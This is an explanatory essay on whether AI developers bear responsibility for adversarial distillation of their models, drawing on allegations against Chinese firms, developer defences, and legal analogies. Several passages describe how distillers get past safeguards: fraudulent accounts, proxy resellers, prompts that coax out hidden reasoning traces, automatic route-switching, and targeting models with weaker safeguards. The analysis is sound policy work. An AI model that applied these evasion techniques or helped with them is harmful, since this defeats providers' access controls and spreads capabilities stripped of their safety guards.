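# Are AI developers responsible for stopping competitors from distilling their models?

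## What distillation is and what has been alleged

Distillation is a way of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers, the companies that train models and sell access to them, routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Since 2025, US developers, and later US government agencies, have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale through accounts they had no right to hold. The Chinese government rejects the accusation.

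If a competitor got access to a model because the accusing developer's safeguards were weak, does that developer share responsibility for what the competitor gained? What safeguards can it reasonably be expected to have?

### From one answer to a trained student

Suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at arithmetic word problems. It sends a stronger model the prompt "Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost?" and the stronger model answers, "Twelve pens are four groups of three. Each group costs £2, so twelve pens cost £8." The developer stores the prompt and the answer as a pair.

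The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, here the teacher's. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the student's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token in the teacher's answer more probable. In symbols, the software lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens yₜ of the answer, where x is the prompt and p is the student's probability. A single pair of prompt and answer changes the student very little. With many thousands of pairs on varied problems, the student learns to split problems into steps as the teacher does, and it can do this with problems that were in none of the pairs.

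Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a model made by the US developer OpenAI. They used a second OpenAI model to translate and rework the answers into 10,750 bilingual examples, then trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, on those examples. The researchers described the method openly in a paper.

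### Four uses in building a model

A developer can do more with a stronger model than imitate its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses and where each fits in the two-phase process of building a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer refines it, partly by supervised fine-tuning and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds.

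In the pens example, the teacher produces synthetic training data. Text from the internet is finite, so developers have models write new tasks, scenarios and solutions. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, alleged in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of imagined conversations between a programmer and a model.

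A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. Traces are more valuable to distillers than answers alone because they give the student model a method to imitate as well as a result. Many US developers hide traces for this reason, and distillers respond by prompting the model to write them out. Anthropic alleged in an earlier post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

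A developer can also use the stronger model to clean its existing training data, by removing duplicates, errors and faulty reasoning, and to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS notes that checking 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, whereas judging whether a model has correctly converted a whole body of software into another programming language takes a great deal. With cleaning and grading, the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, but it still benefits from the teacher's judgement about which material to learn from and which attempts to reward.

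Prompts used for distillation don't have to look suspicious. Anthropic published an approximation of one it had seen repeatedly, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. The company says it recognises a campaign when variations of one such prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

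### Theft, permission and forbidden access

Distillation differs from the theft of a model's weights, or parameters. A thief who copies the weights file has the full model. A distiller sends prompts through the API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model, and collects the same answers any customer would receive. US developers have invested heavily in guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal staff, but CNAS points out that distillation bypasses those defences. However, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to the Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

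Much distillation happens with everyone's consent. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters it publishes for anyone to run. OpenAI sells business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, used distillation in building its open-weight model Olmo 3.

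Permission separates these cases from the disputed ones. With some exceptions, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop rival models, and Mediafax reports similar restrictions at Anthropic. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Chinese developers have no permitted way to buy Claude's answers in bulk from Anthropic.

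Adversarial distillation is distillation at scale through access that the provider has forbidden, for example by using false identities. CNAS reserves the term for distillation that benefits a foreign adversary, which would exclude an American start-up that used the same fake accounts for itself. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, whatever the country. The wider sense better suits a question about developers' safeguards, because whether a check on false identities works doesn't depend on who is behind the account.

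### The accusations in order

The allegations start in January 2025. DeepSeek had just startled the industry with a capable model that it said had cost about $5.6 million to train, and OpenAI accused it of distillation within weeks, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. OpenAI worded the accusation cautiously, saying that DeepSeek may have used its data without permission, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. OpenAI holds the account records that could confirm or refute the suspicion.

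In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported campaigns against their models. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to extract reasoning traces, and OpenAI described the distillers as a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as OpenAI's protections changed. Accounts differ on whom Google accused. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* says that all three companies accused Chinese firms. A CNAS paper says that Google identified no particular actors, but later says that all three companies did. The claim that Google identified no one is more likely to be right, because it explicitly separates Google from the other two companies, while the conflicting statements summarize all three together.

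In its post of 23 February, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic also described its grounds for naming each company:

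- For DeepSeek, accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing, which the company says it traced to specific researchers through request metadata (the technical data that accompanies each request).
- For Moonshot, metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- For MiniMax, metadata and infrastructure, together with timings that fitted the company's public product plans. Anthropic says it caught this campaign in progress and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

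These are sensible kinds of evidence, but Anthropic published only descriptions of them, not the logs, so outsiders cannot check whether the metadata matched a Moonshot executive. The closest thing to corroboration is Anthropic's statement that unnamed industry partners had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also has a stake in the allegations, since the same post argues for export controls on advanced chips, a policy the company has long supported. However, the disclosure was embarrassing for Anthropic, because reporting 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its own service meant admitting that its checks had failed to keep them out.

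The White House repeated the accusation on 23 April in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and techniques for getting round models' restrictions to extract the capabilities of US systems. He called legitimate distillation a valid part of the AI ecosystem. He promised to share intelligence with US companies, help them develop joint countermeasures and explore action against those responsible. He named no specific Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, so outsiders have very little to test.

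Anthropic next accused a far bigger company, Alibaba. In a letter of 10 June, its head of policy, Sarah Heck, told Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Here too, the evidence consists of Anthropic's own counts. By this account, the campaign began a day before the White House memorandum, and Anthropic complained that Alibaba had continued despite the warning, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. In the letter, Anthropic also asked Congress to make it easier for US developers to share information about threats, to close loopholes in the chip controls and to penalise the distillers.

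In July the dispute became diplomatic. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3, but researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) saw no evidence for this. Beijing countered that American firms train on Chinese models, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). US and Chinese officials also discussed the matter privately in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

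The broadest accusation came on 8 September from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also claimed that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it, which is a much stronger claim than Anthropic made in February.

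The agencies listed the models each company had allegedly distilled and, for some companies, the skills it was after. They did not show how they knew. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the advisory "provided no evidence", which is fair on this narrow point. Outsiders can check a few details in the lists against public dates. One odd entry names GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and R1 came out early that year.

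China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to the full translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the accusation baseless. It also argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, that American companies distil Chinese models extensively, and that Washington therefore applies a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

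The double-standard argument has force against anyone who thinks distillation itself is wrong, but less against a complaint about fake accounts, because China's leading models are mostly open-weight and an American company can run them without deceiving anybody. The ministry objected to the "broad geographical restrictions" in American user agreements, which it called unfair, but did not directly answer the allegation of fraud.

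A day later, on 10 September, Anthropic published a second and much larger set of figures. It named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are each count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
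| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a proxy reseller through a shell company. A proxy reseller resells access to a model and hides who the end user is.

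The Alibaba figure cannot simply be added to the one in the June letter, because the two overlap in time. The totals also count exchanges, which are not always training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, and that Moonshot saved at least some of that traffic for training. Most of the exchanges it attributes to Zhipu over one ten-day period were used to clean data that Zhipu had already harvested.

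Five companies appear in both the agencies' advisory and Anthropic's report. The overlap may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities and both documents may rely on the same evidence.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and it had not answered Global Times in June. Moonshot had issued no statement on the Kimi K3 claim when The News International published *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. Others have defended the companies. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who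 attributes the June allegations to anxiety about American dominance. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list in September.

The best evidence from outside the dispute is a November Reuters report on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The Shanghai study is one of them. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. Papers like these are public, and they establish that Chinese developers train models on the output of American models, but not who opened the fraudulent accounts or how many exchanges passed through them. The public still depends on the developers who kept the logs and the agencies that say they have seen evidence for that information.

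### Cause, blame and duty

One episode in the September report shows that "who is responsible?" is more than one question. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu first tried to distill the cybersecurity skills of Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale, but gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US developer's model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

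Zhipu ran the campaign, so it caused whatever gain resulted. But the two developers supplied the answers, and if Zhipu chose its targets for their weaker safeguards, those safeguards also help explain the gain. How much they explain depends on the size of the gain, which is hard to establish. A clean measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the starting model nor the data.

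A party is to blame for a harm only if it helped cause the harm and was at fault. If the allegation is true, Zhipu was at fault because it chose to deceive. Whether a developer was also at fault depends on what it knew, which precautions it could have taken and how much they would have burdened its honest customers. Both can be at fault, just as a burglar and a negligent night guard can both be to blame for the same break-in.

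Who should be obliged to prevent distillation is a question about the future, and the answer can be someone who has done nothing wrong. A landlord who has never started a fire must still fit smoke alarms, because he is well placed to do so. Similar reasoning could put an obligation on developers, on the cloud companies and resellers that handle the traffic, or on governments.

When a developer loses its lead to a competitor, the loss is mainly its own, and a company does not normally have a duty to the public to protect its own advantage. A duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others, has to rest on harm to people other than the developer and its customers. Anthropic says there is such harm, because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or mount cyberattacks.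 If Anthropic is wrong about that, developers still have a commercial reason to stop distillation, but the case for obliging them to is much weaker.

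## The case that developers share the responsibility

Few people have argued outright that a developer shares the blame when a competitor distils its model. Bradley Shimmin, head of data and analytics research at the Futurum Group, a technology research firm, comes closest. After Anthropic complained to Washington about Alibaba, he said that the company "should bear the responsibility of protecting its own servers" without asking the government to do it. He saw no difference between distillation and other fraudulent use of an API, or a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic. He added that since Anthropic had spotted the distillation campaigns, it should be able to protect itself "with little trouble".

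That last step is too quick. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that the campaigns disclosed in February had run for weeks to months and that there was no immediate "silver bullet", according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. A developer often can't recognise a campaign until it has already answered many similar prompts. Shimmin's claim is also narrower than a claim of shared blame, because he says who should guard a company's servers but not that the company wrongs anyone if that protection fails.

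When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, the White House was alleging that Moonshot had copied a model Anthropic had only recently put on sale. Critics could easily have accused Anthropic of carelessness, but officials blamed Moonshot alone. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, reports that Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes two camps in Washington, one that wants to restrict or ban Chinese models and another that thinks nothing improper has happened to American intellectual property. Neither camp, as he describes them, faults the developer. Johnson notes that critics of the US companies do complain that these companies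 trained their own models on other people's work without consent or payment, but that is a charge of hypocrisy and has no bearing on whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate.

American officials came closer to the view a month earlier, in a dispute over who could use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get early access, and later disclosed that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. "They expanded it too far and wide," an official said in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product*. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this account and said the company had not withheld the partner's name. Officials were concerned about access and the risk that users would get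 round safeguards, not about distillation. Still, they held Anthropic responsible for where its model's capabilities ended up, and anyone who accepts that principle has a reason to apply it to distillation too.

### What a developer controls

The full argument starts from the developer's control over its API traffic. CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds: what account holders ask for in their prompts, who they claim to be, where their requests come from and how they use their accounts over time. A developer has "near-total visibility" of all four on its own API. A hospital that might one day suffer a cyberattack planned with a distilled model can neither see that traffic nor interrupt it.

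However, a developer cannot see much of the traffic to its models. Many customers use Claude through Bedrock, a service on which Amazon runs other companies' models. Their requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share their prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic. Anthropic can hardly be at fault for missing a pattern in traffic it could not see, although it chose to sell through a host that makes this promise.

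A developer can decide whether a model is on sale, but it has much less control over who uses it, and may not know who its users are even on its own service. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus.

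Some distillers don't need an account because they buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) contrasts this trade with direct campaigns, which "may be simple enough to stop". Fedasiuk adds that any honest customer can rearrange a model's answers into training data. The premise that developers can control distillation is therefore sound for large campaigns on their own APIs but weak for most other routes.

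### What it knew and what it earned

Developers have had public warning since January 2025, when, after the success of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. From then on, anyone selling access to a leading model could foresee that rivals might distil it. That general warning justified only general precautions. But by 23 February 2026 Anthropic knew much more, including which skills the distillers wanted and that they most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups to open fraudulent accounts.

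The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in its June letter began two months later and involved 28.8 million exchanges, almost twice as many as the three February campaigns combined. Anthropic's September report put Alibaba's exchanges for May to July at over 151 million. Any case that Anthropic was at fault is stronger for this period than for the campaigns it uncovered first. The growth does not prove neglect, since better detection would also raise the count.

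The developer also earns money from the queries. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, those tokens would have cost between $1.5 million and $4 million. Later sums may have been larger. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic said in October its defences had turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic. At the same price, each trillion tokens would bring in $10 million.

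These sums don't show that developers ignored distillation for the money. CNAS argues that a developer loses more by strengthening a competitor than it earns from the queries. Sometimes someone other than the distiller pays for the queries, because some resellers use stolen credentials. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Payment matters mainly for deciding who should pay for prevention. A company that profits from an activity has little ground to object when asked to spend part of the profit on making that activity safer.

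### Which precautions were available

When Anthropic disclosed the first campaigns, it also said that it had strengthened verification on the exploited routes and built tools to detect coordinated accounts. In June it added hidden safeguards to Fable 5 that make the model less useful to people developing competing models. Its terms already prohibited that use. In a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), the company said that enforcing the prohibition through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic thereby accepted a central premise of the case against developers, that their safeguards help determine how much progress rule-breakers make.

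On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company had restricted the movement of reasoning traces between accounts, added a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract them, and imposed bans and usage caps on persistent abusers. The filter blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, according to company figures in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

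Anthropic's October improvement makes it fair to ask why the company lacked such effective defences in February, but it does not prove that the company was negligent then. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a defendant's later repairs to prove earlier negligence, partly because companies might put off repairs if courts allowed it. A plaintiff can use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. The October figures are limited evidence even of feasibility, because they rest on Anthropic's internal evaluations and the company does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. To show fault, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic could have built the same defences earlier at a tolerable cost, or had considered them and put them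 off.

Developers have always been able to prevent distillation very effectively by declining to sell their models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) considers a future in which leading developers keep their models to themselves and use them to build their own software businesses. Outsiders could no longer distil these models, but the developers would become conglomerates with a huge advantage over almost every other company. Milder measures also have drawbacks. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, and Clubic points out that honest customers can receive those charges. Failing to take a precaution therefore counts against a developer only if the precaution was reasonable as well as possible, which requires comparing its drawbacks with the harm it would prevent.

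### Blame for the past, duty for the future

The last premise is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the developer and its customers. Blaming a developer and assigning it a future duty both depend on this premise, but they require different things from it and from the other premises.

| Premise | To blame the developer for a past harm | To oblige it to act in future |
|---|---|---|
| It controls access and can see the traffic | Needed for the particular campaign | Needed for whatever traffic the duty covers |
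| It knows of the risk | Needed at the time of the campaign | Needed, and no longer in doubt |
| It earns money from the queries | Not needed, though it can make a fault worse | Not needed, though it helps justify the cost |
| Others suffer harm | The harm must have happened, and distillation must have contributed | A foreseeable risk is enough |
| Reasonable precautions exist | They must have existed then, and the developer must have neglected them | They must exist now |

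Blame is much harder to establish. Someone would have to connect a particular distillation campaign to a particular model, connect that model to an injury, and show that a precaution the developer neglected would have prevented the injury. The public accusations against Chinese companies describe campaigns, and sometimes models, but do not trace an injury back to a developer's omission.

A duty to act in future requires only a foreseeable danger to other people and a way to reduce it without much burden, regardless of this history. If the October figures hold up, they would therefore be stronger evidence for a duty from now on than for blaming Anthropic for its conduct in the spring.

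### Landlords, banks and personal data

American law already requires some businesses to guard against other people's crimes. Three examples resemble the developer's position, but each differs from it in an important way.

A landlord must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable crime in the parts of a building it controls. The leading case is *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1970. An intruder had assaulted and robbed a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew crime in the building was rising but had let security decline, and the main entrance no longer had a doorman. The court reasoned that only the landlord could protect the hallways. Shops have a similar duty to people lawfully on their premises, according to section 40 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the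 American Law Institute.

Like this landlord, a developer controls access and knows about earlier intrusions. But a landlord's duty protects tenants and a shop's protects visitors, whereas the people a distilled model might harm are strangers to the developer. A closer parallel is a driver who leaves the keys in an unattended car that a thief then steals and crashes into a pedestrian. American courts have disagreed about whether the driver is liable.

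Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which amended the Bank Secrecy Act, requires banks to have procedures for verifying the identity of anyone who opens an account. The regulations make banks collect details such as a name, address and identification number, and check them well enough to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. Section 312 adds further checks on accounts that foreign banks hold, since those banks bring in customers of their own, a difficulty that proxy resellers also create for developers.

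Congress created these duties, and the government enforces them. In *AmSouth Bank v. Dale* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the Bank Secrecy Act gives private parties no right to sue, so a bank that breaks the rules isn't liable under that Act to the people its customer defrauded. The example shows how lawmakers could require customer verification, but it doesn't show that a developer without such checks has already wronged anyone. Even when verification exposes false identities, it can't reveal what a properly identified customer will later do with the answers.

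Companies that hold personal data must protect it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair business practices, and in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015) a federal appeals court agreed that the ban can cover weak cybersecurity. Hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the payment details of hundreds of thousands of customers. The court said that the hackers' crime did not automatically excuse the company, and that Wyndham should have recognised, at least after the second attack, that a court could find its security inadequate. This reasoning fits a developer whose models are the target of repeated distillation campaigns.

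However, Wyndham's guests had entrusted it with their card numbers, and the theft exposed those guests to harm. A model's answers are not normally someone else's secrets. They are also the product, so a developer cannot keep them from customers the way a hotel can keep card numbers private. Any injury to outsiders comes only after another company has trained a model on the answers and someone has misused that model.

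In all three areas, the law holds businesses responsible for taking precautions against other people's crimes. A developer, however, lacks an established relationship with the strangers who might be harmed. Courts may be reluctant to create a duty without such a relationship, but a legislature can impose a duty directly, as Congress did with banks.

### A victim with duties to others

Holding developers responsible can seem like blaming a householder for being burgled. Anthropic says that thousands of fraudulent accounts targeted it and obtained valuable answers, and it reported the campaigns to the public. Holding it responsible would penalize it on top of that loss and give the distillers an excuse. It could also make developers more secretive, which would be a serious problem because outsiders depend on them for most of the evidence.

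The objection holds when the only loss is Anthropic's own lead over its competitors. Harm to third parties is different, because a victim of one wrong can still have been careless about the safety of others. For example, US law requires a quarry to store explosives securely and to report a theft within 24 hours. If thieves take dynamite from a store that the quarry left unlocked, the quarry is a victim of theft but has also endangered the people nearby. The reporting rule also shows how the law can deal with secrecy, by penalising a company for concealing a theft instead of for suffering one.

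The comparison to stolen dynamite works only if distilled models are dangerous to others. The danger of dynamite is well understood, but it is much less certain how much danger a distilled model adds beyond that of a model its maker could have built without distillation.

Blaming the developer doesn't reduce the copier's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. A burglar who walks through an open door has no better excuse than one who breaks a lock, and a distiller who lies about its identity is just as dishonest when the identity check is poor. Even if Zhipu did move to Opus 4.6 because its safeguards were weaker, as Anthropic alleges, the weaker safeguards don't excuse that choice.

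Compensation does have a fixed total, but adding a second defendant need not reduce what the first owes. Suppose a jury values an injury at $1 million and assigns 80 per cent of the responsibility to a deliberate attacker and 20 per cent to a company that negligently failed to prevent the attack. State laws vary, but under the American Law Institute's rules on apportionment, the injured person can recover the full $1 million from either, though not twice. The attacker still owes the whole sum, and the injured person has another source of payment, which is valuable when the attacker is abroad and beyond the court's reach.

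## The case that the blame lies with the copiers and their governments

Some writers hold the distillers and their governments responsible because the distillers are abroad, beyond the reach of American courts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an article on a US national security law website, describes developers' own defences as "triage". It argues that a Chinese company that distils an American model stands to gain a great deal and risks almost nothing, because US prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China. Better defences would still deal with one campaign at a time and leave that incentive in place, so governments have to provide the remedy, through sanctions and similar penalties. Fedasiuk adds that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over training on pirated books, whereas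 no forum exists that could make Moonshot pay Anthropic anything.

The strongest version of the argument is that the developer could not have prevented the extraction. A company that sells a model's answers to the public has to send them to customers it doesn't know, and a determined copier whose government helps it or tolerates the copying will always find a way to become one of those customers.

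### Why a determined copier gets through

A single distillation prompt can look like an honest customer's, so a developer has to recognise a campaign from patterns across many prompts and accounts. The distiller tries to break up those patterns. The Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter works out at an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. Some accounts were busier than others, but the average shows that volume alone need not reveal that an account is being used for distillation.

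Resellers make the patterns even harder to see. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. CNAS adds that resellers route traffic through the same infrastructure as legitimate businesses, so a developer that blocked that infrastructure would also cut off honest customers.

Distillers also adapt quickly. According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. However, switching to a new product is easier than getting round a new defence, and Anthropic did not say whether it was trying to block the campaign at the time.

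In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI allege that copiers use systems that switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one, and quality checks that look for signs of defensive changes to the answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that central systems also divide requests among APIs, cloud providers and other services according to availability and quotas. If this is accurate, blocking one route may only move the traffic to another.

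Copiers who buy conversation logs bypass the developer's account checks. The developer had nothing suspicious to detect when it answered the original customers, and it cannot see the later sale.

But the buyer has less control over which skills it copies, because it gets answers only to what other people asked. It must also wait for customers to start using a new model before any logs exist. The logs contain only what the customer saw. Anthropic has its models summarise their reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware, so an honest customer's transcript would contain a summary instead of the full reasoning trace.

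CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled a capability, others can freely distil that developer's model. If the model is open-weight, they can run it on their own machines, where the American developer can't close their accounts or inspect their traffic. The American developer could therefore stop nine distillation campaigns out of ten and still see the capability spread through the tenth.

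However, later copiers can get only the part of the original model's ability that the first copier captured, and they have to wait until the first copier's model is available. If one successful campaign can supply a whole industry, delaying that campaign or reducing what it collects also becomes more valuable.

### What is known of the Chinese government's part

The public evidence against the Chinese government is much weaker than the evidence against the companies. The three agencies wrote "likely with Chinese government awareness", which means only that the government probably knew. A government can know about a campaign without supporting it, and can support one without directing it. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba are reportedly* notes that the agencies did not allege the government's "blessing", although its reporter thought readers might infer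 it.

CNAS suggests that the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February were "possibly coordinated", because different companies appeared to use similar methods. But Anthropic says the companies used commercial resellers, and buying similar services could make their methods look alike without any coordination.

CNAS also cites a finding by the House Select Committee on China that major resellers send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law requires these carriers to cooperate with the security services, so the state may be able to learn about the campaigns. The routing is weak evidence that the state ordered the campaigns, since state-owned carriers handle most of China's internet traffic.

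The difference between knowing about copying and directing it also affects a state's legal responsibility. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but the state's knowledge of the conduct is not enough.

A state can still be at fault for what it knowingly permits. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. But breaking an American company's terms of service probably does not violate the rights of the United States.

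China's commerce ministry called the advisory baseless and accused Washington of using its security agencies to help private companies, according to National Law Review. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. These general statements do not show what the government knew about particular campaigns. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment on the advisory.

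The argument that developers are powerless hardly depends on whether Beijing directed any distillation, because a distiller can keep trying after repeated failures as long as its own government doesn't intervene.

### Developers' own reasons to stop copying

Another argument is that safeguards help, but nobody needs to require them. CNAS says American developers have "strong incentives" to prevent adversarial distillation, because their businesses depend on having better models than their competitors. If developers already want to stop distillation, a legal duty might add little except paperwork and lawsuits.

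But the developer's commercial interest gives it a reason to prevent only its own losses. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year in engineering and lost customers. It would save the developer $6 million in sales that a rival would otherwise take, and spare other people $8 million in harm from misuse of the distilled model. The safeguard is worth having, because it prevents $14 million in losses for $10 million. A developer that counts only its own losses will reject it, because it would be spending $10 million to save $6 million.

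The same reasoning applies to how much a developer spends. Let p(s) be the chance of extraction after it spends s on safeguards, L its own loss if extraction happens, and H the harm to others. If each extra dollar buys less protection than the last, the developer will stop spending when another dollar reduces its expected loss, p(s) × L, by only a dollar. To account for the harm to others as well, it should spend until another dollar reduces p(s) × (L + H) by only a dollar, which means spending more whenever H is greater than zero.

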